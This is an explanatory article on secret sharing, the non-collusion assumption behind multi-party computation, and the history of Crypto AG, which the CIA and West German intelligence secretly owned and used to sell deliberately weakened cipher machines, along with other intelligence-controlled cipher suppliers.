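# Historical cases of covertly compromised independent security parties

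## What is assumed when a secret is divided among separate parties?

Many security arrangements depend on the independence of the people and companies that run them. A firm may require two officers to sign a large payment, or split a cryptographic key between two suppliers. A web browser accepts an unfamiliar website because a certificate authority, a company whose signed certificates browsers accept as proof of identity, has vouched for it. The user's safety then depends on the two officers not colluding, the two suppliers not secretly being one business, and the certificate authority not taking orders from anyone else. In a number of documented cases since the Second World War, an assumption of this kind was false, and the people who relied on it did not know.

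Trust is divided because of a dilemma in storing keys, which the cryptographer Shamir (1979) described in *How to Share a Secret*. A single copy kept in one guarded place can be lost in one accident, such as a computer breakdown or a sudden death. Extra copies protect against accidents, but each one creates another opening for break-ins, betrayal and human error. Shamir's solution was to divide the key into pieces that are useless until enough of them are combined.

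### A secret in two shares

In this example, the secret is the number 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 26, so counting returns to 0 after 25. The owner draws a random number, say 12, and gives it to one custodian (a party that holds all or part of a secret on behalf of others). The other custodian receives 7 − 12 = −5, which is 21 modulo 26. These two numbers, called shares, add up to the secret modulo 26: 12 + 21 = 33, and 33 − 26 = 7.

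Alone they give nothing. The holder of 12 has a number that the owner drew without regard to the secret. The holder of 21 can reason that if the secret were 0 the other share would be 5, if it were 1 the other share would be 6, and so on through all 26 possibilities. Every secret fits exactly one partner share, and since the owner drew that share at random, every secret remains equally likely. A faster computer does not help, because 21 holds no information about the secret to extract. (Tearing a written message in half is quite different: each holder can read half of it.)

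Custodians can also calculate with shares they cannot interpret. Suppose a second secret, 3, is split into the shares 20 and 9. The first custodian adds 12 and 20 to get 6 modulo 26, and the second adds 21 and 9 to get 4. Adding 6 and 4 gives 10, the sum of the secrets 7 and 3, though neither custodian has seen either secret. This is the simplest case of multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute or sign together without any of them seeing the whole secret.

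### Why someone might divide a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. If one hosting company stores the complete file, a thief who breaks in there, or the company itself, can take all the weights. If the developer instead splits every weight as the 7 was split above and sends one set of shares to each of two hosting companies, a thief who steals from only one of them gets random numbers.

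The hosts would still have to run the model, and research on MPC offers a way to do so. *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes neural-network calculations on shares. Each party adds its own shares, as in the example, and the steps that are not simple sums are approximated using private additions, multiplications and comparisons. Cost is an obstacle. *FuseFSS* (2026) aims to make two-server computation cheaper and simpler to engineer for transformers, the design behind current language models. It is meant to keep users' prompts, and the intermediate values computed from them, confidential. Hiding weights from the hosts would be another use of similar tools, and the developer as well as the user would then depend on the hosts staying independent of each other.

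It takes fewer resources to encrypt the weights and divide only the key, as Shamir proposed for data in general. The key is vulnerable when it is rebuilt for use. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine reads magnetic cards from three executives, rebuilds the signature key, signs, and destroys the copy, so the machine briefly holds the whole secret. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from the US standards institute, describes techniques that avoid rebuilding the key by processing the shares separately. An encrypted model also needs protection when it is used, because a host that receives the decrypted weights can copy them, however many companies held shares of the key.

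### What the mathematics does not prove

The arithmetic above shows that if nobody obtains both shares, nobody learns the secret. It cannot show whether anybody will obtain both, which depends on owners, staff, suppliers and intruders. The scheme therefore relies on the non-collusion assumption, which is that one adversary never controls, or gains the cooperation of, enough custodians to recover the secret. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which concerns a method for running decision trees on private data, calls the assumption "inherent" in two-server designs, because one server cannot rebuild the data and two can. The same paper notes that cryptographic proofs can expose a false output even when all the servers conspire. These proofs protect only the correctness of the answer, since the conspiring servers can still rebuild the data.

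*Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015) points out that non-collusion does not require the parties to be trustworthy, only that they do not cheat together. The secret stays safe with two dishonest custodians as long as they never pool their shares. But an intruder who reads both custodians' machines obtains the secret even if both custodians are honest. The intruder can do this through a passive compromise, copying the shares without altering anything, so the custodians have nothing to notice.

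*Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, a 2024 document from the Internet Architecture Board, treats non-collusion as a fundamental requirement for splitting user data between operators, but acknowledges that technical measures in a protocol cannot currently guarantee it. It adds that two operators who never deal with each other may both pass information to outsiders, who can then combine it. According to the board, contracts, audits and additional parties reduce the risk, but dividing the data further can also increase the number of parties that users must trust not to collude.

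Academic papers usually defend the assumption by pointing to incentives. *MORSE* (2024) imagines two rival cloud companies. If one reveals its share, the other gains proof of a data leak and can invoke privacy law and then take the first company's customers, so neither will reveal its share first. *Prism* (2021) relies on commercial interest, law and the boundaries between jurisdictions, and recommends servers on different clouds. *P²RAG* (2026) repeats an older argument from Microsoft researchers, which adds that separate attackers who break into separate systems may lack the means to coordinate.

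These are reasonable arguments against collusion between the boards of two rival companies, but they don't cover the other possibilities. Two companies with the same secret owner are not real rivals, an employee who sells a share of the secret does not bear the company's losses, and a single attacker who breaks into both systems does not need to coordinate with anyone. *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019) calls two non-colluding servers "perhaps unrealistic in many domains", but argues that the assumption suits its own setting because the likely operators are competitors. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, observe that many academic works simply assume that such servers exist.

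The gap is between nominal independence, which is separateness on paper (in name, brand, registration or contract), and effective independence, which is separateness in fact, so that control of one party gives no control over another. The usual remedies can add nominal independence without adding effective independence. In the debate over the Internet Architecture Board's draft, Bertola (2022), in *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning*, objected that contracts make companies more interdependent, not less. Another message in the same thread pointed out that in existing deployments the two operators who must not collude have a contract with each other. Contracts are still useful because they can forbid sharing and give auditors access, but a signed agreement is poor evidence of effective independence.

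Effective independence is also hard to achieve, which gives builders a reason to settle for less. Dauterman and colleagues surveyed working systems and found that those that actually divided control among organisations needed considerable effort to coordinate. Meta initially needed months to bring one new advertiser into a joint computation. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group, which acts as a second party for other organisations' statistics, had to debug software across organisations that shared no release process.

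### How many parties have to fail

The value of separateness depends on how many failures a design can survive. The two-share example has a full threshold, meaning that an adversary needs every share. Shamir's more general scheme produces *n* shares and has a threshold of *k*. Any *k* shares recover the secret, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing.

For a threshold of two, Shamir's method uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line crosses the vertical axis at height 7 and has a random slope, say 5. The arithmetic is done modulo 29, because the method needs a prime number. The line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22, and each custodian receives one of these points. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. For example, the points at positions 1 and 3 give a slope of (22 − 12) ÷ 2 = 5, and 12 − 5 = 7. One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret, because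 every possible secret has a line that passes through that custodian's point. Shamir uses a parabola for a threshold of three and curves of higher degree for higher thresholds.

Durumeric (2023), in *Re architecting Today's Internet trust and transparency*, counted 1,364 certificate authorities, any one of which could sign a certificate for any website. Having many authorities gives no protection here because, unlike the holders of a divided secret, each can act alone. The ISP Column (2020) concludes that the whole system is only as trustworthy as its worst-performing authority.

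| Structure | What an adversary needs | Example | Effect of one more independent party |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must fail (full threshold) | Every party | The shares 12 and 21 | Theft gets harder, but one lost share destroys the secret |
| Some number must fail | Any *k* of *n* parties | A payment that needs two of three signatures | If *k* stays the same, theft gets easier and loss less likely |
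| Any one failure suffices | One party | Website certificates | Attack gets easier |

Many cryptocurrency accounts belong in the middle row. A multisignature wallet pays out only when a set number of separate keys sign, and some owners add an outside cosigner as a check on themselves. NIST cautions that a higher threshold does not directly mean higher security, since more shares also give an attacker more places to try, and the effect depends on how hard it is to compromise enough of them. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite schemes in which particular combinations of parties can act, as well as schemes with a simple threshold.

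In a variation of Shamir's cheque example, a company gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that with a threshold of three the president can sign alone. The directors chose this arrangement, whereas someone who controls three supposedly separate custodians has the same power without anyone else knowing.

### Five routes to joint compromise

Joint compromise means that one adversary controls several supposedly separate parties. This can happen in at least five ways, and a defence against one may not protect against the others.

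Common ownership is the simplest way to undermine the parties' independence. Two companies can have their own names, offices and customers but the same owner, who can order both to hand over their shares of the secret. This requires no break-in and removes the threat that one company will sue the other.

A common operator has the same effect even when the parties have different owners. Dauterman and colleagues describe a developer who divides users' keys among virtual machines at several cloud companies. The companies are competitors, but the developer administers every machine, so a thief with the developer's credentials can recover every key. They found a similar weakness at firms that hold cryptocurrency for clients by dividing keys among secure devices. One company installs and maintains all the devices, and the customer cannot check that the keys are actually divided.

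An ordinary intruder starts with no access and breaks into the parties one after another. Cachin (2004), in *Distributing Trust on the Internet*, discusses this "mobile" adversary, who may corrupt every server in a system over its lifetime. The standard defense is to refresh the shares. In the example, the custodians could add 5 to one share and subtract 5 from the other, giving 17 and 16, which still sum to 7 modulo 26. A thief who copied the 12 before the refresh and the 16 after it would get 28, or 2 modulo 26, instead of 7. Refreshing doesn't help if the intruder reaches enough custodians between two refreshes, or if the adversary is an owner or operator, who receives the new shares anyway.

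The parties may also depend on a common component, such as the same chip, software library or supplier. A flaw or deliberate backdoor in that component can then expose all of them, which is an example of common-cause failure. Designers can mix suppliers to reduce this risk. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging service Signal guards its users' backup secrets with protected hardware from different platforms, so that it does not trust one manufacturer alone. However, Dauterman and colleagues note that few companies make such hardware, so a system with many parties will probably use the same hardware for some of them. Their proposal lets users verify which code each party runs, but a bug shared by all the parties would pass the check.

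One intelligence service may have agents in every party that holds a share of the secret, even if the companies have different owners, administrators and equipment. The agents need never meet, because the service collects the shares. The companies' incentives matter little here, because the companies themselves have not decided to collude. Effective independence still has some value, because the service must recruit inside each party separately, whereas a single purchase, stolen credential or hidden flaw can open several parties at once.

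### What a single company's failure can show

Some of the best-known compromises each involved a single trusted company: Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence; Juniper, an American firewall maker; and DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. These cases are good evidence of how an adversary gains control of a trusted supplier and how long customers can remain unaware. They are weaker evidence about divided secrets, because they don't show whether an adversary who had compromised one custodian would also have compromised the next.

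The overlap is partial and differs from case to case. One intruder reached all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers, which is relevant to the risk of one intruder compromising several parties, but the servers had the same owner and operator from the start, so they were not separate parties. Crypto AG's customers could in principle have bought from a second manufacturer, but how much that helped would have depended on who controlled that manufacturer. More direct evidence on several parties failing together comes from certificate authorities that traded under separate names, cryptocurrency systems that required several keys, and spy services with agents in more than one institution.

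## How did the CIA and West German intelligence come to own and rig Crypto AG?

Crypto AG made cipher machines, which governments and armies used to scramble messages before sending them by radio or teleprinter. It opened in 1952 in neutral Switzerland, where few export rules limited its choice of customers. From June 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly owned the company. American and West German codebreakers could read much of what customers sent with its machines. The United States had begun influencing the company's sales almost twenty years before the purchase.

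Much of the evidence comes from the two services. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reporters gained access to a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* draws on these documents, and Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who wrote it, advised the reporters on technical matters. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, obtained the CIA history separately. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the history as authentic but finds it often imprecise about Switzerland and wrong in some details. The Swiss Federal Council's *Stellungnahme* (2021), the government's formal reply to GPDel, also describes the joint ownership, so the evidence for it is no longer limited to the leak.

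### From an unwritten agreement to a licence

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, became rich in the Second World War, when an American manufacturer built about 140,000 of his M-209 cipher machines. After the war US codebreakers could read the messages of most countries, largely because most countries used Hagelin's equipment. His next model, the CX-52, threatened to end this access because its wheels moved irregularly, which defeated every existing method of attack on Hagelin machines.

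In January 1950 William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's, proposed a deal in which Hagelin would sell only machines that the Americans could break and let the CIA control sales of the CX models, in return for $700,000. A committee of the US codebreaking agency rejected the plan because it did not trust Hagelin, and Friedman failed again with a revised version in 1951. Hagelin nevertheless behaved as if he had a deal. He gave the Americans details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. Nobody put the arrangement in writing, but the two sides discussed its terms in 1953, 1955 and 1957. In 1953 they also agreed that the United States would have first refusal if Hagelin ever sold the company.

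The Americans had leverage over Hagelin because they could undercut his sales by releasing surplus M-209s onto the market. Even so, the agreement was fragile. In 1957, as unsold CX-52s piled up, Hagelin secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries that were not supposed to get them.

The CIA took over the negotiations in 1958 from the National Security Agency (NSA), by then the main US codebreaking service. The CIA first planned to buy Crypto AG for 2 million dollars through a front company, but in 1959 accountants valued the firm at less than that and the NSA withdrew its support. The CIA settled for a written licensing agreement, which Hagelin signed on 10 November 1960. He kept the company and received 600,000 dollars for lost sales and 75,000 dollars a year as a consultant. He could sell any machine to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, and a chart set out what he could sell to all other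 countries.

Under the licence, Hagelin stopped supplying secure machines to Latin America, whose traffic the NSA wanted to read. He persuaded Brazil to exchange machines that used random tapes, which are unbreakable if operators use them properly, for a model whose messages the Americans could read. Until the mid-1960s, the programme mainly kept strong machines away from certain buyers. It became much more powerful when the NSA began to design the ciphers itself, because the CIA could then place breakable machines with customers anywhere.

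### The purchase of June 1970

In January 1967 a French cipher official told Hagelin that the French and West German governments wanted to buy his company. Hagelin informed his CIA case officer, and more than two years of hesitation followed. The NSA at first did not want to take part in a purchase. It reconsidered in September 1969, after Hagelin reported that the Germans intended to go ahead. The Americans then insisted on excluding the French.

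The CIA and the BND agreed to pay 3.5 million dollars each for Crypto AG. The BND could not cover its half from its own budget, so it asked Siemens, the German electronics company, to provide the money and become a half-owner. Siemens withdrew in December 1969, and the German chancellor's intelligence coordinator raised the cash instead. On 4 June 1970 the BND received the shares for 25 million Swiss francs, about 7 million dollars. A secret memorandum of 12 June gave half of them to the CIA. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the two services signed their agreement in Munich.

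### What each layer of the concealment knew

Hagelin had already created part of the disguise in 1950, when he put his company under a Liechtenstein holding company, the Anstalt Europaeische Handelsgesellschaft, to reduce his taxes. The holding company had bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificates, so a sale need not appear in any public register. A Liechtenstein law firm that did not discuss its clients' affairs provided another entity to pose as the holding company's owner.

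For the 1970 sale, the BND added more intermediaries. It sent the purchase money through the federal property office, which it often used for secret transactions, to a fiduciary in Munich, a company that holds assets for others. The fiduciary bought Hagelin's rights and passed the ownership papers to the property office, which gave them to the BND.

| Party | Part in the arrangement | What it knew about the owners |
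|---|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop, the Liechtenstein law firm | Provided the entity that posed as owner of the holding | Took the Munich fiduciary for the owner |
| Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, the fiduciary | Bought the rights from Hagelin's foundation | Took the property office for the owner |
| Bundesvermögensverwaltung, the federal property office | Supplied the money and received the papers | Knew that it was acting for the BND, but not that the CIA was involved |
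| BND | Transferred half of the shares to the CIA | Knew the whole arrangement |

As a result, the lawyers and the fiduciary could have answered questions honestly and still named the wrong owner. The CIA was the best protected because no intermediary had dealt with it.

Siemens did not own Crypto AG, but it was ready to say it did if anyone became suspicious. It also supplied an advisory board that helped the company with new products. The partners intended French and Swedish intelligence to believe that Siemens was the owner. Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, also believed this, although he knew that the CIA and NSA supplied the designs his engineers were working on.

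Inside Crypto AG, the chief executive, Sture Nyberg, knew the truth, but most of the staff did not. Hagelin did not even tell his son, who had handled the company's sales in the Americas.

Switzerland's federal police investigated Crypto AG's ownership in 1994. According to GPDel, they questioned a former salesman, Hans Bühler, and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. They traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, but admitted in their final report of May 1995 that they could not identify the true owners. Foreign customers, who lacked the police's power to question directors, had even less chance of establishing whether the company was independent. A later chief executive, Armin Huber, used the secrecy as a defence, claiming that the Liechtenstein ownership made outside involvement impossible.

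### How a shift register works

The electronic machines that Crypto AG developed from 1965 used shift registers instead of moving wheels. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the contents move one place left, the leftmost bit comes out, and a new bit fills the empty cell on the right. The machine calculates the new bit by adding the bits in certain cells, called taps, modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 gives 0.

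For example, suppose a four-cell register has taps on its two leftmost cells and starts at 1001, which is the secret key. The first output bit is 1. The taps hold 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the register becomes 0011. At the next step the output bit is 0, the taps hold 0 and 0, and the register becomes 0110. After eight steps the output is 10011010.

The sender adds this output to the message bit by bit, again modulo 2. The message 01101001 becomes 11110011. The receiver sets the same key, produces the same output and adds it to the encrypted text to recover the message.

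This register goes through 15 different states before it repeats, the most that four cells allow. The output over that cycle contains eight 1s and seven 0s, so a customer who only counted them would find nothing odd. But if the designer puts the taps on the first and third cells instead, the same starting key produces a cycle of only six steps.

But a long cycle does not make the cipher safe. Suppose an eavesdropper knows where the taps are and guesses that the message begins with 0110, perhaps because every message from that office opens with the same greeting. Adding 0110 to the first four encrypted bits, 1111, gives 1001, which is the key. The eavesdropper can then run the register and read the rest of the message. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack. Practical machines combined several longer registers, which made the attack harder, and whoever designed the combination could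 control how hard it was.

### How the agencies weakened the machines

Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, first used this freedom on the mechanical CX-52. Users could set that machine so that its cycle was short, which made it easy to break. Jenks lengthened the cycle but made the wheels move in a predictable pattern that he could exploit. Crypto AG advertised the result, the CX-52M, as more secure, and customers ordered many of them. Jenks also worked out how to build a shift register that looked random but that the NSA could break with specially built equipment.

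Crypto Museum says these backdoors were usually weaker ciphers, which an informed codebreaker could solve with enough computing power. It rejects a claim from the 1990s that the machines transmitted their keys with the messages. The one exception it gives is the CSE-280 voice encryptor, which hid its key in the synchronising signal at the start of a transmission.

The weak designs came from the NSA and the Zentralstelle für das Chiffrierwesen (ZfCh), the German cipher authority that worked with the BND. The NSA's experts posed as staff of a cover company, Intercom Associates, and advised Crypto AG directly or through Motorola. For the HC-500 series of the late 1970s, Motorola programmed the NSA's algorithm into a microprocessor. The ZfCh's designs reached Crypto AG through the Siemens advisory board.

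Under the original terms, NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland could buy machines with secure ciphers, while other customers received ciphers that the codebreakers could read. In 1963 the NSA and CIA also agreed to rewrite the machines' manuals so that different customers would have different ideas of how to operate them securely. A customer might then follow its manual exactly and still use the machine in a way that helped the codebreakers.

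When customers found a weakness, Crypto AG usually offered a repair that left the machine breakable. By 1976 the Italians and Egyptians had found that the H-460, the company's first electronic model, was weak. The company took machines back and fitted a new cipher, different for each customer. The NSA could still break the new versions, but it needed more computing power to do so.

Replacement chips solved a similar problem in the HC-500 series. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who owned the company, found that he could break these machines with just 100 characters of known message text. Crypto AG had already sold more than 1,700 of them. Dave Frasier of the NSA designed a new cipher that resisted this attack, and technicians installed it in the portable model by soldering in three new memory chips in place of the old ones. The Argentine navy discovered the weakness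 independently in June and summoned the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, to Buenos Aires, where it accepted his offer of the new chips. The chips protected the navy against the attack it had found, but messages sent on the machines could still be read.

### Engineers who made the ciphers too strong

Most of Crypto AG's engineers wanted to build good cipher machines, and some succeeded. When Egypt complained about the T-450 teleprinter encryptor in 1978, the NSA prepared a modification that it could still break, while Spörndli had designed one that it could not. After an internal crisis, management sent the Egyptians the NSA's version. (Crypto Museum also dates Spörndli's change to 1967, which cannot be right because the T-450 did not go on sale until 1969.) According to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*, Spörndli later confirmed that his manager had told him several times to replace his own algorithm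 with a clearly weaker one.

The owners did not always learn in time that Crypto AG's engineers had made a machine more secure. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, strengthened the CSE-280 for the Syrian army, and by late 1976 the NSA could no longer read Syrian messages. Wagner dismissed him in March 1977. The NSA and CIA had opposed the dismissal because they feared what an angry former employee might reveal. Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner hired the following year, developed a data encryptor with a cipher that the NSA could not break. The agency prepared a weaker chip, but production was too far along by then, and the factory completed 50 secure machines. The owners allowed their sale because the buyers were banks.

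Frutiger gave a different account in 2020, saying he had known about the operation, worked with the CIA and NSA, and resigned for reasons of conscience. Swiss records support at least part of this. GPDel found that in 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and ordered it to build weaknesses into exported machines. So he knew or had guessed the essential facts. Minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola also list him alongside CIA and NSA officials.

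The police asked the army's signals office to check his claims, but it took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. In 1983 the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, though it did find a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and its user documentation. The rewritten manuals could explain this discrepancy, but so could careless mistakes in the documentation.

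The partners eventually decided they needed someone inside the company who knew the secret and had the engineers' respect. With help from Swedish intelligence, they recruited Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, who became scientific adviser around 1980 and reported directly to the chief executive. Widman redesigned his colleagues' strong ciphers so that the agencies could read them. The hardest part of his job was explaining to those colleagues why the changes were necessary. In 1981 he also replaced the HC-500 cipher with one that withstood advanced known-plaintext attacks but that the agencies could read as easily as the old one.

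### What the agencies could read

Crypto Museum reports that by the end of the 1970s the NSA could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced. The figure was 82% for the older mechanical machines and 50% for the CX-52. Without the operation, the figure for electronic machines would supposedly have been closer to 7%, the share of traffic the NSA could read from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor.

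The 96% figure covers only intercepted messages from the rigged electronic models. In 1977, the NSA was reading about 57% of all the enciphered messages it intercepted, from every kind of machine, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG.

Iran was the most productive target. In 1988 the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of the country's traffic. In 1989 the US government also learned from decrypted messages that the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega was hiding in the Vatican's embassy during the American invasion.

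These figures come from accounts based on the services' own papers, and outsiders cannot check them against interception records. The estimates of what codebreakers would have achieved without the operation are especially uncertain, and people who worked on a secret programme have reasons to make it look valuable. There is much stronger evidence that the weaknesses were real and usable. GPDel examined cases in which Switzerland used its knowledge of Crypto AG's weak ciphers to decrypt messages, and the results greatly benefited the Swiss authorities and army.

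### Two owners who distrusted each other

The CIA and BND had many reasons to distrust each other. Germany wanted to sell secure machines to its European allies, while the NSA kept adding NATO members such as Italy, Greece and Spain to the list of countries whose messages it wanted to read. Each partner rejected the other's candidates for head of research. American officials told British codebreakers about the operation without informing the Germans, which caused a serious dispute in 1973.

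The partners also kept methods from each other. In November 1972 the NSA refused to tell ZfCh how to break the H-460 and T-450, whose ciphers predated the joint purchase. It relented the following spring on condition that nobody wrote anything down. The partners shared intercepted messages, but each decrypted them separately and apparently kept the results to itself. ZfCh had no supercomputer until 1985 and relied on its own efficient programs, which it did not share with the NSA.

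None of this brought the operation down, because the partners did not need to trust each other much. They had to agree on weak ciphers and keep their ownership secret, and after that each could benefit on its own. Neither could expose the other without exposing itself. The BND also had a financial reason to continue, since it used its share of the company's profits to pay for other operations. Unlike two rival custodians, the partners could not win customers from each other by revealing a leak.

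The Germans left the partnership because of rising costs, divided loyalties in Europe and fear of exposure after Iran arrested Bühler, the salesman. The partners signed a memorandum in December 1993, and the fiduciary valued the shares at 17.1 million dollars. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994.

Accounts differ on whether the CIA kept sharing the intelligence after the partnership ended. The CIA maintains that it did, as the partners had agreed. A BND officer recalls that the Americans changed some of the ciphers so that the Germans could no longer read them, and that only Swedish help kept the BND from being cut off from the intelligence. Widman had seen joint ownership as a way for the partners to check each other. If the BND officer is right, the CIA began to exclude the BND as soon as it no longer needed the BND's consent.

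By then other governments could also break the company's ciphers. Bart Jacobs, a Dutch professor, revealed in 2020 that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had continued to decrypt Crypto AG traffic through a secret alliance called Maximator.

### What Swiss intelligence knew from 1993

Much of Crypto AG's reputation depended on Swiss neutrality. GPDel found that from autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service did not try to stop this. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the weak ciphers itself. After becoming a civilian agency in 2001, it kept its access to this knowledge with the American services' consent.

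Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew. When the federal police investigated Crypto AG's ownership in 1994 and 1995, the service falsely told them that it had no indication that foreign intelligence was behind the company. Successive defence ministers were unaware of it. In 2017 the director of the successor agency, Markus Seiler, refused to accept a written briefing, and the defence minister did not hear of the matter until August 2019.

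Crypto Museum writes that the Swiss had virtually taken the Germans' place, which is true of their access to intelligence, but they never owned a share of the company. GPDel classed the relationship as intelligence cooperation and concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. The Local (2020) reported that parliament said the government was also partly responsible, although its ministers had not known. GPDel considered the cooperation lawful but held that the service had no authority to put its own interests above a police investigation.

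Every check that GPDel learned of showed that Crypto AG had supplied the Swiss authorities only with strong encryption equipment. GPDel attributed this partly to Swiss experts, who could test the machines the government bought and sometimes influence their design, because Crypto AG developed and built them in Switzerland.

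## Would a second cipher supplier have protected Crypto AG's customers?

A government that distrusted Crypto AG could buy cipher machines from another Western manufacturer, but whether this helped depended on who controlled that manufacturer. Crypto Museum used the leaked CIA and BND papers to compile a list of suppliers. It lists three companies as owned by the intelligence services: Crypto AG, a smaller Swiss firm called Omnisec, and one that it does not name. It lists another 14 as under the services' control, including the electronics groups Philips and Siemens, Datotek of Dallas, Mils Electronic of Austria, and Tele Security Timmann (TST), a small firm near Munich. It lists only Gretag, in Switzerland, and RanData, in Australia, as outside the services' control.

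We can't estimate from the list what proportion of the world's suppliers Western intelligence controlled. The museum calls the list non-exhaustive, and it covers firms that the services had some reason to write about. Nine of the 14 controlled firms were German, as one would expect when one of the two services was the BND. RanData, for example, came to the CIA's attention because Crypto AG's chief executive was about to form a joint venture with it in 1987. The CIA discovered that Australia's codebreaking agency had no hold over RanData and ordered him to cancel.

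According to a syndicated report in the Daily Herald, an American newspaper, Crypto AG at times accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, including in the 1980s. Some of the other 60% may have come from other companies' rigged machines, but careless operators and ciphers that were simply weak would also have contributed.

### What "under control" could mean

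According to BND sources, Western services tried to gain influence over every company seeking to develop or sell encryption equipment. They visited new firms and offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for machines whose messages they could read.

TST accepted. According to Crypto Museum's *TST*, the firm's founder, Klaus-Peter Timmann, cooperated fully and took no money, though he expected the BND to buy him very expensive dinners. The BND still worried that he might sell a customer a secure machine, so it planted an engineer in the firm as a cryptographer, who developed TST's algorithms for several years. The BND withdrew in the early 1990s, after Iran arrested Crypto AG's salesman, and left control of the company to the CIA.

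Crypto Museum reports that Datotek let the NSA influence its algorithms in exchange for an export licence.

Authorities could also control a supplier without weakening its ciphers. Willi Reichert, who later founded Mils, ran a cipher-machine business in Germany in the early 1960s. The German authorities agreed to buy a fixed number of his machines each year, and he agreed not to seek new foreign customers. "Control" could therefore mean anything from a BND employee writing the algorithm to a limit on who could buy the product.

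Gretag refused to cooperate, and the services tried to buy it or damage its sales. After its founder, Edgar Gretener, died, the chemical company Ciba (later Ciba-Geigy) took over the firm and for years would not sell it. When Libya bought Gretag machines and other countries threatened to follow, Crypto AG offered discounts and the BND ran smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment.

### Customers who looked elsewhere

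Chile complained about Crypto AG's weak ciphers and threatened to buy from Datotek, a serious competitor that had about 30% of the market by 1989, according to an estimate in Crypto Museum's *Datotek*. Kjell Ove Widman, the mathematician who secretly weakened Crypto AG's ciphers, replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He could safely claim this because the NSA had a say in licensing and would back him up. He also promised a more secure cipher made only for Chile, and the Chileans stayed. If they had switched to Datotek, they would still have been buying from a company whose algorithms the NSA influenced.

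During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina used voice scramblers from both Datotek and Crypto AG, as well as Crypto AG's digital HC-500 machines for text. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help the British read Argentine traffic, but the Dutch navy shared its ability to read both companies' systems. Crypto Museum's *Datotek DV-505* also reports that British codebreakers broke the Datotek scrambler with Dutch help. After the war, the Argentines realised that someone had been reading their messages and summoned Widman to Buenos Aires. He blamed the analogue scramblers and assured them that the HC-500 was safe, and they kept buying Crypto AG's machines. Using several systems had made it harder for them to tell which one had failed.

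Widman questioned the Egyptians and found that they were criticising features unrelated to security, so he knew they were guessing. Egypt remained suspicious anyway and changed suppliers, buying equipment from Mils in neutral Austria. According to the leaked papers, the BND controlled Mils at the time.

This may not have been a bad choice. Crypto Museum's *Mils Electronic* says the extent of the control is unclear and suggests that Mils may only have withheld certain products from certain customers. The company specialised in one-time systems, which are unbreakable if used correctly, and former employees say that customers of these systems always generated their own keys. The change may have protected Egypt's messages if it bought a one-time system, but if it bought a machine with an ordinary cipher, the BND may still have been able to read them.

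Egypt could hardly have discovered the connection from the outside. Even Crypto Museum, which investigated Mils at length with access to part of the company's archives, described it as one of the last independent manufacturers. The suppliers also overlapped in less secret ways. An engineer who had developed voice encryption at TST became joint head of Mils, although nothing indicates that he knew of intelligence control at either firm. Mils sold a secure telephone that was a Philips model with a Philips cipher chip, so a customer choosing between the two brands would have been comparing the same device.

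### Gretag's customers and Omnisec

Gretag offered better protection, at least for a time. The NSA's success rate was 7% against Gretag's machines and 96% against Crypto AG's rigged electronic ones. Crypto Museum's *Gretag* specifies that the 7% applies to models built in the late 1970s, and that the NSA could break most of the early ones. Independence from the CIA therefore did not guarantee a strong cipher. The two percentages also come from different customers' messages, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a wide gap.

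Other adversaries were also interested in Gretag. In 1983 Cuban intelligence gave East Germany's Stasi a description and analysis of Gretag's TC-803, which Brazil, Venezuela, Argentina, Libya, Morocco and Spain used. Crypto Museum considers it uncertain whether either service broke the machine.

In 1987 Ciba-Geigy was uncomfortable with the secrecy of Gretag's sales to foreign governments and armies and with pressure from intelligence services, so it passed that business to Omnisec. About ten employees could move with the business, and Gretag at first continued to build the machines. A customer would have had little reason to think the risk had changed.

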